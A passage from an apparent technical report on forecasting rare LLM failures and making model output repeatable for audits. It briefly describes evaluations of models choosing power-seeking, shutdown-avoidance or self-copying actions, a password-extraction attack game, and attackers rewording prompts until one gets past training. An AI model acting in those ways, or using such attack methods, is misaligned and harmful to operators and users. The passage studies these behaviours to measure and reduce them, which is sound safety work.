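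The Gumbel-tail forecasts underestimated worst-query risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal ones. The average Gumbel-tail error fell from about 2.0 orders of magnitude with 100 test prompts to 1.3 with 1,000, while the log-normal error hardly changed. The gap between the methods is widest for behaviour frequency because a small error in the height of a flat line greatly shifts the point where it crosses a threshold.

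The worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, rising to 86% for forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. If 72% of the forecasts had errors below one order of magnitude, the other 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, or a factor of about 3,000. The method is therefore usually roughly right, but some of its forecasts are useless, and the auditor cannot tell in advance which ones.

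In another experiment, the model chose between two actions in multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. The prompts were 100,000 different sets of instructions for an assistant, and the failure probability was the chance of choosing the misaligned action. Forecasts of the worst-query risk were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the log-normal method. In the cases that matter most, where no test prompt had made the misaligned action the more likely choice, the errors were 14 and 18 points. When the researchers averaged over sets of ten questions, the two methods did about equally well.

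### What stood in for harm

The fixed sentence in these tests was a short harmful answer that the researchers had written in advance. Its exact probability can be computed in one pass through the model, which made it practical to score millions of prompts. But a model can give the same information in many other words, so this probability is only a small part of the prompt's failure probability. The key-word measure is the probability of the most informative word in that sentence, given the words before it. This probability is higher, but it applies when a user can write the start of the model's answer.

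A smaller study used real repeated sampling on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers drew 100 answers to each of 10,000 prompts, or 500 where failures were scarce, and counted an answer as a failure if it contained the key word anywhere. Forecasts for up to 10,000 prompts had an average error of 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 1.5. Assuming that the worst prompt in deployment would match the worst in the test gave an average error of 0.47 orders of magnitude. When the worst prompt's failure rate exceeded 50% in deployment but not in the test, the forecast predicted this 75% of the time.

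This is encouraging, but the failures were not rare. With 100 answers per prompt, the lowest nonzero failure rate the researchers could record was 1%, so a forecast could be off by at most two orders of magnitude. The 0.17 is therefore not comparable with the 1.7 in the main tests.

Counting failures also gives no usable score for a prompt with no observed failures, a problem that exact probabilities avoid. The method therefore needs at least ten prompts that have already failed, so an auditor who sees only the model's answers cannot use it to extrapolate from a test with no failures.

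Even with enough failures, noise in the estimates can look like a tail of risky prompts. The highest estimates are partly luck, as they are for prompts found by a search, so a line fitted through them could predict riskier prompts in deployment even if every prompt had the same failure probability. New runs on the ten prompts would reveal the mistake.

Angell and colleagues replace the stand-ins with their importance-sampling estimates of each prompt's failure probability. They randomly divided their 7,725 rewordings of harmful requests into a test set (30%) and a deployment set (70%). From the test set they took F(τ), the share of prompts with a failure probability of τ or less, and forecast the chance that the worst of n new prompts exceeds τ:

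1 − F(τ)ⁿ

If 1 test prompt in 200 exceeds the threshold, the chance that at least one new prompt will exceed it is 39% for 100 prompts and 99% for 1,000. The forecasts agreed well with results on the deployment set for several thresholds.

This was an easier problem in two ways. The formula does not extrapolate, so if no test prompt exceeds τ, it gives a chance of zero however large the deployment is. The prompts also seem to have been divided by individual rewording. If so, nearly every request had rewordings in both sets, and the result is much weaker evidence about new requests than about new wordings of familiar ones. Angell and colleagues suggest feeding their estimates into the Gumbel-tail method, which would combine realistic failure probabilities with extrapolation, but they did not test this.

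### Where the line goes wrong

Jones and colleagues compare their method to measuring a lake's temperature at a few shallow depths and predicting how cold it is further down. The comparison also shows how their forecasts could fail, because many lakes have a layer where the temperature drops abruptly, and shallow readings don't reveal it.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the most thorough analysis of such errors. The forecast is too high if the tail thins out faster than the line, and too low if it thins out more slowly. The forecast can also be far too low if the test lacks a rare kind of prompt. If 1 prompt in 10,000 uses a trick that gets past the model's training, a test of 1,000 prompts will probably contain none, and its ten highest scores will all come from ordinary prompts. A better fit can't fix this, because the test scores contain no information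 about the trick.

Schwarzer and Niekum checked the method on real user messages marked as toxic in the WildChat collection. They counted an answer as a failure if it began with an offensive word, and each test had 44 prompts. For all eleven open models, from 270 million to 32 billion parameters, the forecast was too low at some deployment sizes. At each model's worst deployment size, the forecast was typically too low by a factor of 5 to 246, depending on the model, with no clear trend by model size.

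Those figures overstate the usual error, since 44 prompts is a very small test and each factor comes from the least favourable deployment size. Forecasts on real messages erred in both directions. The average forecast from 5,000 prompts to 50,000 was too high for answer length and for a toxicity score. For a measure based on offensive words, the average forecast was too low with 1,000 test prompts and too high with 5,000 or 25,000. An auditor therefore cannot correct the forecast with a fixed margin learned from another behaviour.

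The choice of ten points also introduces errors, even when the tail is perfectly straight. The method treats the highest of 1,000 scores as a 1-in-1,001 event, but its average rarity on a logarithmic scale is about 1 in 1,800, so the fitted line rises too fast. Schwarzer and Niekum calculate that when the deployment is 100 times the size of the test, the average forecast matches the expected worst score from 4.6 times as many prompts as the deployment contains. This bias probably helps explain why only a third of Jones and colleagues' forecasts were too low. Using different plotting positions removes it.

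Chance variation is harder to remove. A slope estimated from ten scores is typically off by about a third. In the worked example, an error of that size in either direction would change the 2% forecast for 100,000 prompts to 0.9% or 4%, and the 29% forecast for a billion prompts to 11% or 50%. Jones and colleagues roughly halved the error in behaviour frequency by averaging forecasts from many separate test sets, but that takes many more test prompts.

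These forecasts assume that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. Schwarzer and Niekum deliberately broke that assumption in a game where the model must keep a password secret. When they took the test prompts only from the mildest family of attacks and the deployment prompts from the others, the typical error grew from about 1.8 to 3.7 orders of magnitude. The forecast was too low in 67 of 70 cases.

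As with a bound, the auditor can adjust for a limited mismatch. If high-scoring prompts are at most ten times as common in deployment as in the test, the auditor can forecast for ten times as many prompts, which raises the 2% in the example to 5%.

Users who learn from the model's answers are a more serious problem. Jones and colleagues assume that each prompt is independent of the results of earlier ones. A person who searches by keeping whichever wording gets closest to a failure can find prompts in 1,000 attempts that a million random draws would miss.

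Schwarzer and Niekum's remedy is to train the model further until its riskiest prompts fall on the line. In the password game, this cut the squared forecast error about 60-fold. Their first attempt on the toxic messages also produced excellent forecasts, but the trained models they checked no longer gave usable replies to ordinary prompts, and most replies were strings of asterisks. A gentler version left the models working and cut the squared error about threefold. Audits of models trained this way should use measures that the training did not use.

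### Why a forecast is weaker than a bound

A bound from a clean test has a known chance of being wrong if the draws are independent and from the right distribution, and the grader is reliable. A Gumbel-tail forecast relies on the same conditions, also assumes a straight tail, and has no confidence level. Jones and colleagues list uncertainty estimates among future improvements.

Without assuming that the straight line continues, an auditor can conclude much less from the same data. Suppose the highest failure probability in a test of 1,000 prompts is 10⁻³. By the rule of three, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that at most 0.3% of all prompts have a higher failure probability. The model might fail every time on those prompts, so the upper bound on the average failure rate is about 0.4%. If the line in the worked example held for all prompts, the average would be about 8 in a million,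 which is 500 times lower, and nearly all of that difference comes from the assumption.

Even if the line were perfectly accurate, the worst prompt could exceed the forecast. The forecast for n prompts is the level that one prompt in n exceeds on average, so the worst of n random prompts exceeds it about 63% of the time. To be 95% sure of covering the worst of 100,000 prompts, the auditor would have to read the line at about 2 million prompts, where the forecast is 7% instead of 2%.

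An auditor can check the line by fitting it to part of the test and comparing it with the rest, but only up to the number of prompts available. Jones and colleagues never extrapolated by as much as a thousandfold. They expect the method to extend to billions of prompts, because that requires only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic scale. That increase is small on the plot, but each further tenfold increase adds kinds of prompt that no test has sampled.

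The forecasts are better suited to deciding where to search for failures next. Jones and colleagues used them to choose between two models for writing attack prompts, a cheap one that could write many and an expensive one that could write fewer. Choosing by forecast gave the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that won more often. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecast was right 79% of the time.

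## Making a model's output repeatable

An auditor who finds a failure will want to reproduce it, and an operator may want the same request to get the same answer every time. Engineers call a repeatable system "deterministic", but they use the word for three different things: greedy decoding, sampling from a recorded seed, and arithmetic that gives identical bits on every run. A system can have any one of these without the other two.

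| What the operator fixes | Does the same request always get the same answer? |
| --- | --- |
| Greedy decoding only | No, because small changes in the scores can change which token is highest |
| Recorded seed only | No, because the same draw can land on another token when the probabilities shift |
| Identical arithmetic only | No, because each run draws new random numbers |
| Identical arithmetic and greedy decoding | Yes |
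| Identical arithmetic and a recorded seed | Yes |

Repeatable output therefore needs identical arithmetic together with either greedy decoding or a recorded seed.

### How a rounding error becomes a different answer

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1000, 4, 4 and 4:

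- From left to right, 1000 + 4 = 1004, which rounds to 1000. The same happens with the other two fours, so the total is 1000.
- In pairs, 1000 + 4 again rounds to 1000, but 4 + 4 = 8, and 1000 + 8 = 1008 rounds to 1010.

A language model adds up long lists of numbers for every token, and the order of addition depends on the batch, the group of requests the server is processing together. *CORUN* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a chip that has two processing units. If one request is alone on the chip, the software splits its sum between the units, which gives the paired order. If four requests arrive together, each unit takes whole requests and adds the numbers in each from left to right. In the example above, the sum would be 1010 if the request ran alone and 1000 if it arrived with three others.

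Such differences are usually too small to matter, but they can change which of two nearly tied tokens ranks first. *BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026) records a case in which one token's score moved from 24.625 to 24.5 at the 280th step of a greedy answer, so another token ranked first and the rest of the answer changed. If the software stored the scores in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, this was the smallest change possible, because neighbouring numbers of that size are 0.125 apart in that format.

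Once a token differs between two runs, every later token depends on it, so the answers diverge. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, reports on 1,000 greedy answers from a large Qwen3 model to the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman". The model gave 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

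In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) saw the same pattern when they sent 350 requests to Llama-3.1-8B, first one at a time and then under load. The two answers to a request often matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference, most pairs had almost no matching tokens at the same positions.

Many of these changes affect only the wording, but some affect the result. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *Detent* that a change in server load alone altered the model's answer to 33 of 1,319 school maths problems. When Qi and colleagues tested a model on calling software functions, a change in the batch altered the call for 2 of 188 queries.

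### Why parallel hardware is not the main cause

Thinking Machines Lab multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a graphics chip and got results that were identical to the last bit, although the chip was rounding and working in parallel throughout. This is evidence against a common explanation for why a model's output varies, which is that the chip runs thousands of calculations in parallel and adds the results in whatever order they finish.

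When a language model generates text, it normally uses none of the operations that add numbers in the order they are completed. If a server receives exactly the same set of requests, it gives exactly the same outputs. The outputs vary because the server's load varies, and no single user can see or control that load. Ordinary processors have the same problem.

On an H100 chip, Qi and colleagues got different greedy answers to the same prompt even when it was the only request. The default attention routine from the chip maker's software library caused the variation, which stopped when they disabled the routine. An auditor should therefore check that a prompt sent alone gets the same answer each time before attributing variation to batching.

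Because of batch dependence, the same prompt can fail on some greedy runs and not on others when the server is shared. If "New York City" had been the failure in the Feynman experiment, the prompt's greedy failure probability would have been 0.8%. An auditor who ran that prompt 1,000 times on an otherwise idle server might repeat the same calculation each time and learn no more than from a single run. Greedy tests on a system without repeatable arithmetic should therefore run under realistic load.

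### Fixing the order of the additions

The most direct remedy is to rewrite the kernels, the small programs that carry out each operation on the chip, so that their results do not depend on the batch. Thinking Machines Lab did this for the three operations that add up many numbers: normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention. Attention combines information from all earlier tokens, and ordinary kernels divide that work according to how many processing units are free. With 1,000 earlier tokens, they might use four blocks of 250. The new kernel always uses blocks of 256, here three full blocks and one of 232, so the division does not change with the chip's workload. With these kernels, all 1,000 Feynman answers were identical.

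Fixing the order slows the server down, because no single order is fastest for every batch. In Thinking Machines Lab's test, a server that normally took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short answers took 55 seconds with the new kernels, or 42 after some improvement.

The widely used serving programs vLLM and SGLang now have optional modes built on this idea. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that SGLang's deterministic mode is slower by an average of 34%. In one 50-trial test, the ordinary mode produced 18 different outputs and the deterministic mode produced one. SGLang can also repeat sampled answers. It computes random noise from the request's seed, adds it to the token scores and picks the highest total, which gives every token its usual probability. The other requests in the batch do not affect the noise.

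The slowdown can be much larger on bigger systems. Xin and colleagues ran models with 30 and 70 billion parameters on four chips, and the deterministic modes took between 1.67 and 10.3 times as long per token as ordinary serving. They argue that much of this slowdown is unnecessary. Many fast kernels already give the same result in any batch, and results vary because the server uses the batch size to choose between kernels. Their system, Detent, fixes the values that determine this choice in advance, and it took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long as ordinary serving. The operator has to tune those values to the expected traffic, because values tuned for a different kind of traffic made the server up to about four times slower.

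### Checking the answer afterwards

Deterministic modes built on special kernels usually apply to the whole batch, so one user who needs repeatable output slows down everyone else. Gond and colleagues measured this on SGLang, where eleven ordinary requests together produced 931 tokens per second. When one of the eleven required repeatable output, the total fell to about 415, a loss they report as 56%.

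Their own system, LLM-42, uses the ordinary kernels and checks the protected request afterwards:

1. The model writes a few dozen tokens in the usual fast way.
2. The software recomputes those tokens in a single pass that always has the same size, and therefore the same order of additions.
3. It keeps the tokens up to the first mismatch, replaces the mismatched token with the one from the check, and discards the rest.
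4. The model continues from there, and the user sees only checked tokens.

Checking is fast because the chip can process many known tokens at once but must generate new ones one at a time. With one of eleven requests protected, LLM-42 produced 911 tokens per second, 2% below ordinary serving.

The advantage shrinks when many requests need protection, though measurements differ on how much. With every request protected, Gond and colleagues found that LLM-42 was still faster than SGLang's deterministic mode in all but one workload, while Zhao and colleagues, who built a competing system, found LLM-42 slower than vLLM's deterministic mode. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, LLM-42 discarded 18% of its tokens with an 8-billion-parameter model and 45% with a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks. They suggest that a tiny numerical change can send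 a token to a different sub-network, making the two calculations differ by much more than rounding.

*MarginGate* (Chu, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) reduces checking by recomputing only the steps where the leading tokens are nearly tied. The method depends on choosing the right threshold for a near tie, because a numerical change larger than expected could flip a token that the software did not check.

### Padding the batch to a fixed size

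CoRun, the system of Zhao and colleagues, uses ordinary kernels but keeps the batch size fixed. It processes each prompt alone, then generates all the answers in a batch of exactly 256 places, filling empty places with dummy tokens. Most ordinary kernels treat every place in a batch of a given size the same way, so a request's result does not depend on its place or on the other requests in the batch. CoRun also ties the random number generator to the request, because a request that moved to another place when another finished could otherwise receive different random numbers.

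CoRun processed 15% to 324% more tokens per second than vLLM's deterministic mode. It suits large test runs that keep most of the 256 places full. It was slower than vLLM's mode when there was a single active request and more than 64 places, because nearly all the computation was on dummy tokens.

Zhao and colleagues prove that the output does not depend on the other requests if the kernels behave as described and the model, hardware, software and number of chips stay the same. Their direct test used only 32 prompts per model and at most eight tokens per answer. But they compared the exact probabilities of the chosen tokens as well as the tokens themselves, and numerical changes would appear in the probabilities long before an answer diverged.

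BlockLock applies a similar idea to selected requests. It keeps a protected request's position and padded length fixed while the other requests in the batch change. It was more than twice as fast as vLLM's deterministic mode, but it does not guarantee the same output if the batch size changes.

These are the reported costs relative to ordinary serving. The models, chips and loads differ, so the figures do not rank the methods.

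| Method | Reported cost |
| --- | --- |
| Thinking Machines Lab's kernels | 42 seconds instead of 26 for 1,000 answers |
| SGLang's deterministic mode | 34% slower on average with an 8-billion-parameter model |
| LLM-42 | 2% fewer tokens per second with one of eleven requests protected |
| CoRun | 32.6 milliseconds instead of 19.4 for one step with 32 requests |
| Detent | 4% to 17% more time per token |

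### Testing and proving the promise

Besides varying the batch, a server may process a long prompt in several pieces or reuse results from an earlier request. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines deterministic operation by its result. For a fixed model and configuration, two requests with the same prompt and sampler state must get bit-identical scores and the same tokens at every position that both answers reach.

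By this standard, existing deterministic modes sometimes fail. Qin and colleagues compared scores for the same text under different server conditions. For Llama-3.1-8B, three of the four configurations they tried matched every time. For Gemma3-4B, none did:

| Condition that varied | vLLM's deterministic mode | SGLang's deterministic mode |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Batch | 193 of 296 matched | 206 of 296 matched |
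| Splitting of the prompt | 0 of 90 | 70 of 90 |
| Reading a text instead of writing it | 5 of 384 | 5 of 384 |
| Reuse of earlier results | 11 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

Both columns use FlashAttention 3 for attention. A mismatch in the scores can leave every token unchanged, so the table overstates how often users would see a different answer. But it shows that an auditor should test the exact model and configuration in use instead of relying on the name of a setting.

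Outputs from Vosti, the system Qin and colleagues built, matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. A computer-checked proof shows that scheduling and stored results never change what a request receives, and that the kernels always add in the same order. The proof assumes that the compiler and the chip work as specified. Vosti generated tokens 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's deterministic mode, but was slower than ordinary serving and SGLang's deterministic mode. It runs on a single chip and does not support mixture-of-experts models.

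The proof covers only repeatability. Qin and colleagues point out that a program returning the same meaningless token every time would satisfy their definition.

### Stored results as a hidden input

Servers save time by keeping the intermediate results for a prompt and reusing them when another request begins with the same text. Agents benefit most because they resend their whole history at every step. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) measured how this reuse affects greedy output, with each request run alone to exclude the effects of batching.

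With reuse of stored results switched off, every run of 80 agent tasks repeated exactly, in all ten combinations of model, number format and serving program. Switching it on changed what the agent wrote in a large share of the tasks. For Qwen2.5-7B on the serving program llama.cpp, the share was 37.4% with 16-bit weights and 82.5% with weights quantised, or rounded, to four bits. The order of additions is probably the reason again. The server computed the stored results for the agent's earlier output one token at a time, but with reuse off it recomputes the same tokens in large groups.

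Most of the increase in changed tasks with quantised models came from the way llama.cpp calculates with quantised weights, so other programs may behave differently. Extra near-ties created by rounding the weights seem to explain little of it. Between 16-bit and three-bit weights, near-ties became only about 1.2 times as common, while the numerical disturbance from reuse grew 4.9-fold. Running the four-bit weights through the 16-bit kernels reduced the share of changed tasks to 33.4%.

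A server's history can also change the output. By default, llama.cpp keeps a second store of whole conversations. Repeating the same 80 tasks changed the output of 31 with that store on and of one with it off. Restoring the stored results to the same state before each run made the output repeat exactly, so the server was deterministic, but its output depended on those stored results as well as the request.

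The changes did not clearly raise or lower accuracy. On 500 maths problems, the four-bit model got 459 right with reuse and 453 without, a difference that chance could easily explain. Reuse probably also has little effect on an auditor's estimate of a failure rate from sampling. In the four-bit model, it typically changed the gap between the top two scores by 0.16, which changes the odds between those two tokens by about 17%. However, an auditor who wants to replay one particular failure has to switch reuse off or restore the same stored results.

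### Why an agent's run may still change

Even with a perfectly repeatable model, an agent may behave differently tomorrow, because repeatability applies only to identical inputs. Hydari and Iqbal list the places where an agent's input can change:

- The software may assemble a different prompt, with other search results, memories, instructions or tools.
- A database, web page or file may have changed since the last run.
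- The prompt may include the current time, or a tool may respond too slowly and trigger a retry.
- The provider may have updated the model or the serving software without telling the user.

In the refund example, the agent's order lookup might return "in transit" on Monday and "delivered" on Tuesday. The customer's message is the same, but the model receives different text and may act differently. Neither greedy decoding nor a recorded seed can prevent this.

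The chance of a difference, like the chance of a failure, grows with the length of the task. If batch effects independently change 1 in 100 tool calls, roughly the rate Qi and colleagues saw, about 39% of tasks with 50 calls will contain at least one changed call. After that call, the agent may be working with different information.

To replay a run, the operator has to keep the full text the model received at each step, the tool results, the model and software versions, the decoding settings and any seed. Hydari and Iqbal suggest replacing live tools with recorded results or a snapshot of the environment. Recorded results work only while the agent makes the same calls as before. If an auditor changes the prompt to see whether a failure disappears, the agent may look up an order that the original run never did. That order won't be in the recorded results, but the agent can still find it in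 a snapshot of the order database.

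## Whether high-stakes uses should require deterministic decoding

Operators can make a model's output repeatable, so a regulator could require them to do so for uses such as medical triage, credit decisions or aircraft maintenance. The rule could mandate either repeatable output, which a recorded seed can provide, or greedy decoding, which also changes how often the model fails. Most arguments for a rule support only repeatable output.

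### The case for a requirement

Repeatable output makes incidents much cheaper to investigate. Suppose the support agent wrongly denies a refund, and the same prompt produces that error once in 10,000 runs. An investigator who simply reruns the prompt will need 10,000 runs on average to see the denial again, which would cost $440. If the run repeats exactly, the investigator needs only one rerun.

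Deterministic decoding also makes it easier for engineers to compare versions of a system. If two versions each fail in 1% of runs, their failure counts over 1,000 runs each will often differ by three or four through chance. When greedy output is repeatable, any changed verdict on the same prompt comes from a change in the system. Hydari and Iqbal recommend deterministic or seeded runs for such tests because these runs help engineers trace a change in behaviour to the prompt, the tool definitions, the software that reads the model's output, or the model itself. They add that this does not mean deployed agents should always decode deterministically.

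With deterministic decoding, users who send a prompt from the test will get the same answer the auditor saw. That is a strong guarantee, but most users will send prompts that the test did not include.

Hatta (2026) argues in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* that outsiders need to be able to check that building a model from its declared inputs produces exactly the declared result, because nobody can audit a trillion-parameter model by reading it. The same reasoning applies to a model in use. If its runs are repeatable, an auditor can rerun a random sample of the operator's logged queries and confirm that the certified model wrote the answers and nobody edited them afterwards.

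Fairness and security are two more reasons to require deterministic decoding. Two customers who send the same request should not get different decisions because of random sampling. A user also should not be able to press "regenerate" until a bad answer appears. If a prompt fails once in 10,000 runs, a user who tries it 10,000 times has a 63% chance of seeing a failure, whereas repeatable greedy decoding returns the same acceptable answer every time.

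Greedy decoding provides these benefits only if the arithmetic is also repeatable. Joshi and colleagues cite tests in which accuracy at temperature zero varied by double-digit percentages between repeated runs.

### Greedy decoding moves the chance from answers to prompts

The mixed traffic from the discussion of temperature shows what greedy decoding does to the failure rate. There, 99.9% of prompts fail with probability 10⁻⁴ and 0.1% fail with probability 0.6, and each answer depends on a single choice between a good and a bad token. Under sampling, the average failure rate is

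0.999 × 10⁻⁴ + 0.001 × 0.6 ≈ 0.07%

Greedy decoding never fails on the ordinary prompts and always fails on the bad ones, so its average failure rate is 0.10%. For a million users who send one prompt each, the expected numbers are:

| | Sampling | Greedy decoding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Failures on ordinary prompts | 100 | 0 |
| Failures on bad prompts | 600 | 1,000 |
| All failures | 700 | 1,000 |
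| Good answers to bad prompts | 400 | 0 |

Greedy decoding does better under other assumptions. If the ordinary prompts failed once in 1,000 runs, sampling would fail 0.16% of the time and greedy decoding 0.10%. The two methods fail equally often when ordinary prompts fail about 4 times in 10,000 runs. If the bad prompts failed 40% of the time instead of 60%, greedy decoding would never fail. The auditor cannot know which case applies without measuring how often each kind of prompt fails.

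Greedy decoding does not reduce the number of prompts needed for that measurement. The only remaining randomness is in which prompt arrives, as in Wu and Hilton's experiments, and a test with no failures still needs about 3 million fresh prompts to support a threshold of 10⁻⁶.

When the answer is a single choice between two tokens, a certificate for sampling also limits the failure rate of greedy decoding. Greedy decoding picks the more likely token, so it can fail only on prompts where sampling fails at least half the time. If these prompts make up a fraction q of the traffic, the sampled failure rate P is at least q/2, so q is at most 2P. A sampled failure rate below 10⁻⁶ therefore means a greedy failure rate below 2 × 10⁻⁶.

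Long answers have no such limit. In the earlier example of 200 tokens at 0.9 each, the greedy answer has a probability of less than one in a billion. If only that answer breaks the rule, the model almost never fails on the prompt under sampling but always fails under greedy decoding.

The fairness argument is also weaker than it looks, because two people in the same situation rarely use exactly the same words. Suppose two customers are owed the same refund, and the agent has a 51% chance of wrongly denying it given one customer's wording and a 49% chance given the other's. Under sampling, they face nearly the same risk. Under greedy decoding, the agent always denies the first customer and never denies the second. Customers have reason to complain if their refunds depend on how they phrased the request, just as they do if their refunds depend on a random number.

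Greedy decoding prevents an attacker from getting a different answer by resending the same question, but the attacker can still reword it. If 1 rewording in 100 causes a failure, 100 independent attempts have a 63% chance of including at least one. Joshi and colleagues point out that an exploit, once found, then works reliably. In the earlier example, 1,000 people copied a message that got a false refund half the time, so the retailer paid about 500 refunds. With greedy decoding, it would pay all 1,000 if the model's answer to that message were a refund, and none otherwise.

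An operator worried about the "regenerate" button can limit its use. If a prompt fails once in 10,000 runs, five attempts have a 0.05% chance of producing a failure.

### What a recorded seed changes

If the arithmetic is repeatable, recording the seed makes it possible to replay a run without greedy decoding. The software picks a new random seed for each request and logs it. Because the seed does not depend on the prompt, a prompt that fails in 60% of runs still fails at that rate, and the average failure rate in the example stays at 0.07%.

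Reusing one seed for every request would be a mistake. In the refund example at temperature 1, the agent denies the request when the random number is above about 0.981. If the shared seed produces 0.99 as its first random number, the agent denies every request with those probabilities, and if it produces 0.5, the agent denies none of them. The failure rate averaged over all seeds is still 1.9%, but every customer's request is decided with the same seed.

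An operator can make the same request return the same answer, even when the user clicks "Regenerate", by computing the seed from the request and a secret key. In the two-group example, about 60% of the bad prompts would then always fail and the rest never would, so the average failure rate stays near 0.07%. However, a user can still get a new draw by changing a comma. Greedy decoding usually withstands such edits on the ordinary prompts, where the bad token is much less likely than the top token.

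### Whether operators can comply

Operators who run an open model themselves can choose greedy decoding and make the arithmetic give identical results each time the same input is run, though this second step slows the model somewhat. Customers of the large providers often do not have these options.

Anthropic tells developers to omit temperature, top-p and top-k for Claude Fable 5.2, and it rejects some values with an error. AWS's page *Claude Fable 5* lists the limits for the Amazon-hosted version of that older model. Temperature must be 1.0 if the developer sets it, top-p must be at least 0.99 if set, and top-k is unavailable.

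Google deprecated the same three settings on 21 July 2026. Its service ignores them for Gemini 3.6 Flash, and Google plans to return an error for them in later generations. Ignoring the settings is worse for an auditor than rejecting them, because an operator can send a temperature of zero, receive no error, and wrongly believe that the system decodes greedily.

For Gemini 4, Google Cloud tells developers to remove the settings from their requests. It advises anyone who wants more determinism from Gemini 3 models to write explicit rules into the system instruction, the standing text the model receives before the user's message. Clear rules may well make one decision much more probable, but they do not stop the software from drawing at random.

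OpenAI has similar restrictions. In the developer-forum thread *GPT-5 models*, a user reports that GPT-5 mini rejected a temperature of 0.2 with a message that only the default of 1 is supported. For GPT-5.2, OpenAI allowed temperature and top-p only with reasoning effort set to "none". OpenAI does not offer that effort level for GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, so if the GPT-5.2 rule still applies, neither model accepts either setting. The Chinese company Moonshot also fixes both settings for one of its Kimi models with a thinking mode.

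One technical argument against requiring deterministic decoding comes from Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide*, which strongly recommends a temperature of 1.0 and warns that lower values may cause looping or worse performance, particularly on complex mathematical and reasoning tasks. Greedy decoding is the extreme case of a low temperature, and with it, a prompt that sends the model into a loop will do so for everyone who sends it.

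A rule requiring greedy decoding would exclude the many hosted models that don't offer it, or force their makers to offer a mode that at least one of them advises against. The effect on safety would depend on what operators used instead. If a hosted model fails once in 10,000 uses and the best model an operator can run itself fails once in 1,000, switching would lead to ten times as many failures. Providers could probably allow greedy decoding if enough customers needed it, but it might still make their models reason less well.

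### Keeping records is a different duty

A legal duty to keep records is much weaker than a duty to reproduce a decision, and neither requires greedy decoding. Article 12 of the EU AI Act, for example, says that high-risk systems must be technically able to record events automatically over their lifetime. An operator can record events under any decoding settings, but to reproduce a decision, the operator also needs repeatable output. Only a duty to decode greedily would change the failure rate.

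A rule that asks for "consistent" or "reproducible" performance leaves more room for argument. Joshi and colleagues distinguish three kinds of stability that such words might mean:

- Bitwise determinism means that the output repeats exactly.
- Distributional reproducibility means that each kind of outcome keeps the same frequency.
- Semantic stability means that the meaning or the decision stays the same even if the wording varies.

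A certificate for a failure rate requires only that the distribution of outputs be reproducible, not each output. Joshi and colleagues consider bitwise determinism very valuable for debugging, regression tests and some scientific audits, but argue against making it the default goal. Standards can also require less than exact reproduction. Hatta notes that the Open Source AI Definition, published in October 2024, requires developers to provide enough information about their data to build a "substantially equivalent" system.

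With a good log, investigators can answer most questions about an incident without any replay. Hydari and Iqbal would have the log include the action the software read from the model's output, the results of any checks, and the retries. These records show what the agent did and why no safeguard stopped it.

Operators should keep their own copy of requests, because the provider's copy may not be available when they need it. New projects on the paid tier of one of Google's main interfaces have stored requests by default since 26 October 2026, but the operator can switch this off. Anthropic requires 30-day data retention for Claude Fable 5.2, but an operator's customer may complain about a refund months later.

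An outside auditor may not be able to replay a stored conversation with Claude Fable 5.2 exactly, because the model's reasoning comes back in blocks that work only in the account that produced them or in a linked one. If another account sends such a block, Anthropic's software removes it and processes the request anyway, so the model continues without its earlier reasoning. A block is also valid only after the exact text that came before it, so an investigator who changes an earlier message to see whether the failure disappears must leave out the reasoning that followed it. The operator should therefore run the replay from its own account while the auditor watches, and both should treat an edited conversation as a new experiment.

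A provider may also replace the model. On 8 October 2026, Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash, eight weeks after it released the older model. No decoding setting protects an operator against that. A rule requiring providers to disclose their decoding settings, give notice of changes and keep certified models available for a stated period would do more for auditors than a rule about greedy decoding.

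After an incident, the auditor should also rerun the prompt with fresh random draws, which a purely greedy system does not allow. If 60 of 100 new runs fail, the prompt often triggers failures, and the developer can look for others like it. If none fail, the incident was probably an unlucky draw on an ordinary prompt, and a repair aimed at that prompt would achieve little.

### Truncation, votes and checks

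Several other methods reduce the failure rate more in the two-group example:

| Method | Failures on ordinary prompts | Failures on bad prompts | Average failure rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sampling | 0.01% | 60% | 0.070% |
| Greedy decoding | 0 | 100% | 0.100% |
| Sampling with top-p 0.999 | 0 | 60% | 0.060% |
| Majority of three samples | 0.000003% | 64.8% | 0.065% |
| Bad action only if three samples agree on it | almost 0 | 21.6% | 0.022% |

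Truncation at 0.999 removes the bad token from the ordinary prompts, as greedy decoding does, without making the bad prompts worse. This works only because the failure depends on one very improbable token.

In a majority vote, the software runs the prompt three times and follows the decision that at least two runs share. If each run fails with probability p, and the runs are independent, the vote fails with probability

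3p² − 2p³

With a majority vote over three independent runs, a prompt that fails 1% of the time in a single run fails only 0.03% of the time. A prompt that fails 60% of the time gets worse and fails 64.8% of the time, because most of its runs fail. Adding more runs lowers the first rate further and raises the second. With 101 runs, the prompt that failed 60% of the time fails about 98% of the time, so a large vote comes close to greedy decoding.

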